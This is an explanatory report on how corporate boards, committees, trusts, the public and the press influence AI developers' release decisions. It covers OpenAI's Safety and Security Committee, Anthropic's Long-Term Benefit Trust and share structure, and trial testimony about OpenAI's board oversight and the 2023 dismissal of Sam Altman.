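# Whether board, public and press oversight shape AI developers' deployment decisions

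## What would show that oversight changed a deployment decision?

AI developers decide, within the law, whether to release, withhold, limit or withdraw a system. Directors, members of the public and journalists try to influence those decisions. It is hard to tell how often they succeed, because outsiders rarely see how a company reaches a decision.

In July 2026 Meta dropped an Instagram feature that made images from people's public accounts, three days after launching it (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). That September OpenAI held back an unreleased model over concerns its own researchers had raised (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). Public reaction is a plausible cause of the Instagram feature's removal, because anyone could see the feature, object to it and stop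 using it. The public had no access to OpenAI's model, so an explanation of that delay has to start inside the company, with what the tests found, who objected and who had the authority to wait.

### Kinds of deployment decision

A deployment decision is a developer's choice to release, delay, restrict, withdraw, reinstate or keep offering an AI system, whether to the public or only to its own staff. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also include decisions about how and under what conditions people can use a system, such as releasing it in stages or only to selected users. They write that if the risk is still unacceptable after the developer has added safeguards, it should add more, halt the deployment or recall the model.

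OpenAI delayed its model Astra in August 2026, pausing parts of the work but still planning to release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had withdrawn its video app Sora entirely in March 2026, as Khaleej Times' *Meta removes AI feature Muse on Instagram after days of backlash* (2026) noted. A withdrawal is voluntary if no legal order requires it.

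Keeping a product in service is also a decision, even though nothing visibly changes. Sometimes a company has already given up that choice in a contract. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes a contract that bars the suppliers from denying service to particular government bodies or halting it under boycott pressure. Google had more freedom to withdraw in June 2018, when it announced that it would let a military contract lapse the following year.

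Decisions to deploy a system inside the company are the hardest to observe. Developers often run their most advanced systems internally first. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about these decisions than about public releases. Some researchers suspect that companies have hardly any internal rules for internal deployment.

Even public decisions can be hard to classify. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey wrote that Meta was discontinuing its feature, while Khaleej Times wrote that Meta had paused it. NPR called OpenAI's September decision a delay, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) described it as a choice not to release the model. Outsiders cannot tell a delay from a cancellation until the model appears. Anyone counting withdrawals therefore needs a rule in advance, such as counting a product as withdrawn only if it stays unavailable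 for six months.

### Who oversees, and by what route

Board oversight means supervision of executives by directors, or by a committee or trust with powers over them. Directors can refuse or postpone a release, or dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when they briefly removed Sam Altman. Internal safety and ethics teams may have neither power, in which case they have to persuade someone who does.

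The public has no vote on a release, but people can stop using the product, and the developer's employees can resign. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without its August pause. The company had already lost its head of ethics and its head of safety systems. Freedman is an outsider describing resignations that didn't happen, so his argument shows how the threat of resignations could change a deployment decision but is weak evidence that it did.

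Public opposition can also affect a company through an authority with the power to block its plans. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* describes a case in which residents mobilised in early 2024 against a planned data centre. In October the local Board of Aldermen removed data centres from the permitted land uses, which effectively ended the project. The dispute concerned a building, but opponents of an AI product can similarly complain to a regulator.

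Journalists influence companies almost entirely through other people. A summary of governance research in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* says the media document companies' conduct and draw attention to it. Investors can replace directors, sell their shares or sue, and customers can choose another product. Coverage matters to executives mainly when they expect one of these groups to act on it. Companies name such consequences in their own disclosures. For example, a passage in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) lists lawsuits, reputational harm and closer regulatory scrutiny among the possible results of harm from a company's AI tools. But companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk, so such a passage is not evidence that press coverage has ever stopped a launch.

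Each route would leave a different trace:

| Source of oversight | Route | Trace that an outsider might find |
|---|---|---|
| Board or internal body | Veto or delay | A dated instruction to executives, with minutes that give the reason |
| Board | Dismissal | A new chief executive, then a change of plan |
| Public | Lost users | A fall in use before the decision |
| Public | Lost staff | Resignation letters that name the product |
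| Press | Damaged reputation | Internal messages that cite the coverage |
| Public or press | Prompting regulators | A complaint or official inquiry that predates the decision |

### Accountability

Accountability combines answerability, the duty to explain a decision, with the listener's power to impose a consequence for it. Either can exist without the other. A user who cancels a subscription imposes a small consequence but hears no explanation, while a reporter may get an explanation but can't penalise a bad one. A board that can question and dismiss executives has both. The press covered a 30-day hunger strike aimed at the developer Anthropic in 2025, but this publicity alone created no duty to answer, and *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* found no report of any dialogue from the company.

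Answerability also requires an identifiable person or team. OpenAI used to have a named team responsible for judging whether a model had reached a critical level of risk, so regulators, reporters and staff could later identify who had made that judgement. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* raised the worry that, after the reorganisation, nobody might have the standing to make that judgement openly. It also acknowledged that specialists may do better analysis when they sit beside the engineers. A change that improves the safety work can therefore make it harder to hold anyone responsible for the result.

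### Formal power, use and deterrence

A body can have formal power, meaning that its rules allow it to act, without ever using it. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of its nonprofit parent's board, the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not tell O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, whether it had ever halted or altered a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that OpenAI's commitments on safety oversight could be a very big deal or mere words on paper, and that it was too early to know which.

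The researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, proposed a stricter test in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The contribution of a committee that keeps its proceedings confidential is hard to judge that way, because an outsider can verify that a model came out late and still not know who delayed it.

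Formal power can also lose its effect while the rules stay the same. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) calls oversight "ethics suppression" when it exists formally but has little practical influence on decisions. Reviewers may have no way to take an objection higher, release schedules may leave them no time, or so many departments may share responsibility that none can stop a launch. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. These sources can reveal a pattern, but they seldom record what happened in the meeting where executives approved a release. Frimpong also designed the study to explore processes, not to isolate causes.

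A committee can deter launches without using its veto, because executives may drop plans they expect it to reject. Suppose executives are considering ten launches, of which the committee would reject three. If they foresee the objections, they propose only the other seven, and the committee approves them all. Its record then contains no vetoes, although it prevented three launches. The record would also contain none if the committee approved everything, or if it was strict but the executives were cautious enough to drop the three launches anyway. A count of vetoes cannot distinguish these cases. Internal drafts might, if they showed which launches executives were planning before the committee gained its powers, or which ones they abandoned after informally consulting its members.

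### Why cause is hard to establish

Oversight changed a decision if the developer would otherwise have decided differently. Strong evidence would include a dated release plan, a later objection, and a revised plan with reasons recorded at the time. Ideally, nothing else important would have happened between the two plans. Outsiders almost never obtain all of this evidence. Disclosure rules help more with releases than with cancellations. Some require developers to give their reasons for going ahead, as Ziosi and colleagues note, but a cancelled launch produces no such document.

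That gap creates a selection problem, because the cases we can observe differ systematically from those we cannot. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, ran a keyword search for abandoned systems in a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies, and found 143 candidates. After removing 52, including systems that the owner had only updated or later brought back, they had 91 cases from 2016 to 2025. In 77 of these, or 85%, the organisation abandoned the system after deploying it. The repository relies on public reports, which projects cancelled during planning rarely attract, so this figure does not show that companies seldom cancel projects before release. Chappidi and Singh therefore also surveyed practitioners about systems that their organisations had dropped and systems that had gone ahead against the respondent's judgement.

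In the same study, Chappidi and Singh sort the causes of withdrawals into six groups, which often overlap: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, technical difficulties in development, organisational dynamics, shortage of resources, and legal or regulatory concerns. They count protest, fear of repercussions and damage to reputation as stakeholder feedback only where the feedback itself made the organisation take a problem seriously. This is the right causal standard, but it is hard to apply to press reports, because a company may cite its users' complaints when it ends a product that was also losing money.

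Journalists tend to write more about products that hurt more people, and lawsuits and lost customers can give executives reasons to withdraw those products regardless of the coverage. Heavy coverage would therefore precede many withdrawals even if no executive read it.

Developers also tend to face several pressures at once, so timing alone cannot show how much each one contributed to a decision. ETV Bharat's *Meta Removes Instagram AI Image Tool That Generated Images From Public Profiles* (2026) reported that within days of the Instagram launch, users, a talent agency and the actors' union had objected, and an Indian official had said that the government would examine the feature's legality if it received a complaint. NPR reported that OpenAI announced its September delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump.

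### Measuring the time to withdrawal

Comparing many products partly avoids the difficulty of inferring motives from a single case. The usual measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event, such as a withdrawal, happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that companies with governance structure A withdraw 4% of their remaining criticised products each week, while companies with structure B withdraw 2%. The hazard ratio is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so in any given week a criticised product still on the market is twice as likely to be withdrawn under structure A as under structure B.

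The weekly rates also determine how long products last. After *t* weeks, the share still on the market is 0.96<sup>*t*</sup> under structure A and 0.98<sup>*t*</sup> under structure B, so the median time to withdrawal is about 17 weeks under A and 35 weeks under B. A count of withdrawals after two years would show much less of this difference, since about 99% of products would have been withdrawn under A and 88% under B. The hazard rate also uses data from products still on sale when a study ends, because each one counts for the weeks in which it could have been withdrawn but was not.

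None of this proves that structure A made companies act faster. Suppose the choice of structure has no effect, and companies under both structures withdraw severely harmful products at 4% a week and milder ones at 2%. If all the criticised products under A are severely harmful and all those under B are milder, the hazard ratio and medians will be the same as before.

The sorting need not be so complete. Let companies of both kinds withdraw 5% of severe products and 1% of milder ones each week, and give each structure 400 criticised products in different mixtures:

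| Structure | Severe products | Withdrawn in week 1 | Milder products | Withdrawn in week 1 | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 15 | 100 | 1 | 16 of 400 = 4% |
| B | 100 | 5 | 300 | 3 | 8 of 400 = 2% |

The overall hazard ratio in the first week is again 2, but it is 1 among products of equal severity. The overall rates fall in later weeks because the severe products leave first, and the medians are about 19 and 46 weeks.

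Comparing products of similar severity, as rated by people who do not know which ones companies later withdrew, may not solve the problem, because severity may itself depend on governance. A board that blocks the most dangerous launches leaves only milder products on the market, and companies withdraw those slowly. In a study of withdrawals alone, that board would look less effective than one that allowed dangerous products to launch and then withdrew them quickly.

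## What power do AI developers' boards have over releases?

Executives at AI developers usually decide whether to release a model. A board can stop a particular launch or replace the people who approve launches. OpenAI has given a board committee the power to stop a launch, while Anthropic relies more on an independent trust that chooses directors.

### OpenAI's committee

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that staff propose, then recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and can accept whatever risk remains, so the group has no veto. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review that decision and demand information about it, and the board can reverse it.

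OpenAI has had two boards since October 2025. One governs OpenAI Group, which runs the business and is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside investors' returns. The other governs the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the Group and can appoint and remove its directors. The Group's directors can dismiss the chief executive, as an earlier board did with Sam Altman in 2023. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board, but it also oversees safety and security practices across the Group.

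The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, spent about a year reviewing this reorganisation. Both made the SSC's powers a condition of letting it proceed, California in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and Delaware in a statement of no objection. Delaware's terms let the committee require extra safeguards and halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' financial interests.

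On paper, the SSC can halt a release without anyone else's consent. This is stronger than the power to delay that OpenAI described in September 2024, since a delay assumes that the model will come out eventually. OpenAI also wrote then that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could act without the other directors. Even after the agreements, Kolter, the committee's chair, used mild language, telling O'Brien that it could request delays until certain safeguards were in place, which would depend on someone else agreeing.

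The Foundation's board appoints the committee's members, who are directors. In 2024 they were Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He still advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but has withdrawn from its work on OpenAI and from all its model evaluations.

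Christiano's expertise matters because the committee learns much of what it knows from the executives it oversees. OpenAI's leadership briefs it on safety evaluations before major releases, and it also receives reports on how models behave after release. Its first known review covered the launch criteria and safety test results for the model o1. Members can talk regularly to the company's safety and security staff, so they may hear about a problem that a briefing omits. Under the 2025 agreements, Kolter can also attend the Group's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.

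Under the agreements, Delaware also gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the Group's board. Christiano helps to meet that condition because he attends the Group's board only as a non-voting observer. But Bret Taylor chairs both the Group's board and the Foundation's board that supervises it. A director who sits on both boards helps to set the Group's commercial plans and must then help decide, as a member of the Foundation's board, whether to interrupt them.

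### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit parent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
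| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is meant to have five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Trustees cannot cancel a launch. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, noted that the filing denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's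 *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out. To stop a release that executives wanted, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected to overrule the executives, or replace them with directors who would, and that could take longer than the launch itself.

A trust can also leave its power unused. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post, described the board in early October, before the share sale. The company's charter entitled the trust to elect four of seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since May. Until the trustees filled it, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie.

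The founders' voting share was added after the first draft of the filing, which left control with the trust, according to a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The share now carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, no matter how many new Class A shares the company issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of the seven can normally decide, and Amodei cannot do so alone. If the founders fail to agree, its votes are generally cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. Each founder also owns more than 240 million Class A shares, counting some options, and can vote those separately.

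Press accounts differ on how the trust and the stockholders divide the board. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an AI-assisted rewrite of a CTV News story, reported that the trust elects three directors and the other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates a seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. Anthropic states in the filing that the directors elected by the trust will form a majority. The two accounts are consistent if the seventh director counts as one of the trust's, even though the committee must consent. The newsletter thezvi, in a close reading of the filing, similarly described one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest.

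Without the nominating committee's consent, the trust could freely choose only three of the seven directors, one short of a majority. Head Topics reported that the founders are likely to control that committee. Nasdaq's rules allow Anthropic's nominating committee not to be independent, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

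The founders can also overrule the trust if enough employees join them, thezvi wrote. Employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. Outside investors cannot overrule the trust on their own. Before the share sale, loops found, the charter gave other stockholders no way to override the trust, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required its consent. But loops suspected that the trust's private agreement contained some means of dissolving it.

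The founders' voting share has no fixed expiry date. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which described the final prospectus after shares began trading on 19 November, a transition starts once the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 consecutive days. A further 450 days must pass before the company takes back the share. The trust's share can outlast the founders' share. After most founders have left, the board will move to three-year terms, with about a third of its seats up for election each year, so investors would need more than one annual meeting to replace the directors they elect.

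Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard named its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected Narasimhan, and loops inferred by elimination that it also elected Liddell. But Anthropic's 2024 safety framework gave release decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. Both were co-founders and are among the seven people who control the Class F share.

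### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers have nothing like the SSC or the trust. Their executives decide on releases, and their boards have only the general powers that company law gives any board, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. Whether directors could use that power against a determined founder depends largely on who elects them. Mark Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta, and Legal 500 reported a court challenge to a change in Meta's share structure meant to preserve that control. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose share sale in June 2026 concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

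The second column below reflects the safety frameworks that these companies published in 2025.

| Developer | Who decides | Who can veto | Who can remove the decider | Public use of a veto on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Executives, after internal safety councils review the plan | The councils can withhold approval; senior Google executives can overrule a launch | Executives and the board of Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of votes | None known |
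| Meta | Senior executives, after internal review | Zuckerberg | The board in law, Zuckerberg in practice | None known |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | The chief executive or the board | The board, which shareholders elect with one vote per share | None known |
| xAI | Executives under Musk | Musk | SpaceX's board in law, Musk in practice | None known |

Microsoft is the only one of the four where outside shareholders could vote out the board against a founder's wishes. This makes its executives more answerable to investors, but more answerable for safety only if investors care about it.

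### Should boards be protected from investors?

Holding back a finished model costs a developer revenue immediately, while investors may never see the harm this prevents. If investors could replace the directors, a board might approve a launch that it thought dangerous. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the trust or the founders, so they cannot punish the board for doing this, though they can still sell their shares.

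Founder control can protect a cautious founder from impatient investors, but investors sometimes want more caution than executives do, and the same control lets a reckless founder ignore them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years it had resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise the issue at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times. Meta could ignore them because Zuckerberg controlled the company.

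Sincere founders may also be wrong about what benefits humanity. Head Topics quoted Sarah Kreps of Cornell University as saying that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* argued that shareholders could do nothing if Anthropic's management was not up to its task, and that it was unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders had lost their commitment to safety.

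The case for insulating boards from investors depends on whether someone else can correct the founders. At OpenAI the Foundation can, and the agreements with the attorneys general give public officials a reason to intervene if the company weakens the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's trust offers less protection than its majority suggests, because the founders have a say over one of its seats and can overrule it with employees' help. The trust is therefore least effective when it disagrees with the founders.

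Controlling the votes does not remove all commercial pressure either. Anthropic has committed to computing contracts that it cannot cancel, worth roughly $500 billion by the Los Angeles Times' estimate. It must pay for them whether or not it releases its next model on time.

### What the companies have put in writing

A board's legal powers are of little use if nobody has specified when to use them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria assess how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its decisions. The governance criteria cover who makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, internal and external audit, board oversight,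 risk culture and transparency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%, but a company that matched the best score on each governance criterion would have reached 75%. This 55-percentage-point gap was the widest of the four areas. It is hard to attribute to immature science, because every practice needed to reach 75% already appeared in some competitor's framework.

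Some of the lowest scores were on criteria about people who might oppose a release. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

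These scores measure companies' documents, not their conduct. A company may have a strong safety team despite a vague framework, or ignore a precise one. The scoring also involved judgement, and companies got credit for making a commitment regardless of its quality. But vagueness is still a problem, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a promise that never specified who would do what.

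### A test for claims of control

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell real control from a description of it. A company that claims someone can stop a dangerous system should provide four things: a named person, not a committee or job title, who owns the decision; the date the arrangement took effect; a number that others can check; and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. For the fourth, the company may instead admit that nobody has used or tested the stop. By this standard, a company that leaves out any of the four has not shown that anyone can stop the system.

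OpenAI's SSC has had its authority since September 2024 and wider powers since October 2025. Kolter is the committee's public face, but the framework gives release decisions to the chief executive or an unnamed delegate, so outsiders may not know who approved a particular model. OpenAI has not published how many releases the committee challenged or changed, and Kolter has declined to say whether it ever stopped one. OpenAI held back models in August and September 2026, which shows that someone in the company could stop a release, but not that the committee could.

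Anthropic's arrangements also have specific dates, and its 2024 policy identified who approved releases. The company has not published how many of those approvers' decisions were challenged or reversed, and there is no public case of the trust removing a director to prevent a launch. Anthropic therefore fails the test, as do the other four companies.

Outside evaluators would not change this result by themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome these commitments but consider them weaker than bank supervision, in which the supervisor can order a bank to stop and the bank cannot dismiss the supervisor. They found no AI laboratory that had named anyone outside the company who could stop any of its activities.

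The test rewards disclosure, so a company with a weak committee could pass it by publishing a frank report. It is still useful because it relies on information that companies could release without revealing how their models work. For example, OpenAI could publish how many times the SSC had halted a release, even if the number were zero, and keep the committee's discussions confidential. Rosenbacke and colleagues would learn more from the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. That figure would include launches that executives postponed after a difficult briefing, which a count of vetoes would miss.

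## Did boards control AI releases before 2026?

Before 2026, no AI developer published how often its board had changed a release, so the evidence comes from a lawsuit, companies' own statements and interviews with journalists. OpenAI's directors learned of some releases late, and they dismissed the chief executive but had to reinstate him within five days. Internal committees at Google, Microsoft and IBM refused some products, though mostly minor ones.

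To control a release, a board or committee must know about it in time and have the power to refuse. It must also be able to maintain its refusal despite the reaction of staff, customers and investors.

### What OpenAI's directors knew about releases

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it through xAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, former directors and executives testified to the jury about how OpenAI had released its products.

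ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then an OpenAI director, testified that the board learned of the launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*). Toner had seen screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Toner had concluded that Sam Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

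OpenAI board members Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined after Toner left, had already answered this complaint in The Economist in 2024. They wrote that ChatGPT began as a research project and used GPT-3.5, which had been available for more than eight months. This explains why executives might not have thought the launch needed the board's attention. Their account does not contradict Toner or Zilis, and it shows how a rule that covers only new models can miss an important product.

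The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI ran jointly with its largest investor, Microsoft, reviewed new models before release. It was separate from the board of directors, so the directors relied on Altman to tell them what it had decided. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

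Microsoft also tested GPT-4 on users in India before the DSB, which it helped to run, had approved it. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi quotes The New Yorker's account of how the directors found out. Altman had briefed them for many hours without mentioning the test. As the director Tasha McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. The New Yorker described the system as an early version of ChatGPT, while the Journal's report, which Windows Central summarised, identified it as the unreleased GPT-4. In 2024, Microsoft first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used OpenAI's models, then acknowledged that some had used GPT-4 without the DSB's prior review. The directors could not object to the test because they had not heard about it.

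Mira Murati testified that Altman told her, when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Hagey had reported in 2025 that the model was GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper model OpenAI announced in November 2023, and that when Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he denied giving Altman that advice.

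None of this establishes that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, had included the episode in a memo to directors, but only because Murati had told him about it. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a review. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer's answer is not evidence that the alleged events happened, because his role, as Piedmont Exedra noted, was to say what they would mean if Molo proved them.

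Altman rejected the charge of dishonesty, calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" on the stand, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Molo reminded him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to or misled them. Altman answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice.

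On 18 May the jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The finding was advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Fortune, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

Several witnesses had reasons to favour one side. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Murati and Sutskever each now run a competitor to OpenAI, though Sutskever still has a financial interest in OpenAI. The testimony about ChatGPT is the most reliable, because two directors gave similar accounts and OpenAI did not dispute them in its reply. The evidence on GPT-4 Turbo supports the narrower claim that Murati believed Altman had misled her about whether the model needed a review.

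### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 the board's main sanction was to dismiss the chief executive. Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing this for at least a year but waited until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession, leaving six: Altman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

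Sutskever sent Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

On Thursday 16 November the four directors voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive.

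On 17 November Sutskever told Altman by video call that the board had fired him. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the decision moments before the announcement. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that evening.

By Saturday 18 November, executives and investors were pressing for Altman's return. At one meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him. At another, Murati and her colleagues said the executive team would leave unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that he opposed the merger, that the other directors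 were much more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday 19 November Altman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate, but the talks failed. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch.

On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. Most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 750 eventually signed, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

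Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined.

### Why the dismissal failed

Directors can threaten to dismiss a chief executive only if they can cope with the consequences. Microsoft's offer let OpenAI's staff leave together and continue similar work under the same boss. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion.

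Sutskever recalled that when executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. Directors who sincerely believe this are harder to pressure because they can accept a collapse. But by Monday, a collapse would have moved much of OpenAI's staff to Microsoft, where they would have continued the work outside the authority of the nonprofit's directors.

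OpenAI staff had used the threat of leaving before they used it to protect Altman in 2023. According to The New Yorker, quoted by thezvi, executives once considered raising money by playing governments off against one another, and dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. One former employee thought Altman had always cared more about losing staff than about the risk of provoking a conflict between great powers.

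The directors' own mistakes may also explain the failure. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not checked Murati's claims with the others involved, and he did not know whether any director had interviewed the people he suggested. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. Murati testified that Altman had created chaos and sometimes deceived her. But she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted him to remain chief executive because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart. With better evidence and a successor the staff accepted, the board might have kept more of its employees. One case is not enough to determine how much of the failure was due to poor preparation and how much was because staff could easily leave.

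OpenAI's board did not dismiss Altman to stop a particular release either. Toner testified that the dismissal had no single cause, and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Murati testified that safety was not her main concern. She was troubled by Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". In March 2024, OpenAI announced that an outside law firm's investigation had found a breakdown in trust, and that the directors had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. The company published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached this conclusion.

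However, the complaint about honesty did affect safety oversight, because the directors could not judge a release if they did not trust what Altman told them about it. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" on this point. Dismissing him was a drastic response to that problem, and it would not by itself have changed any product already on the market.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee up to 2025

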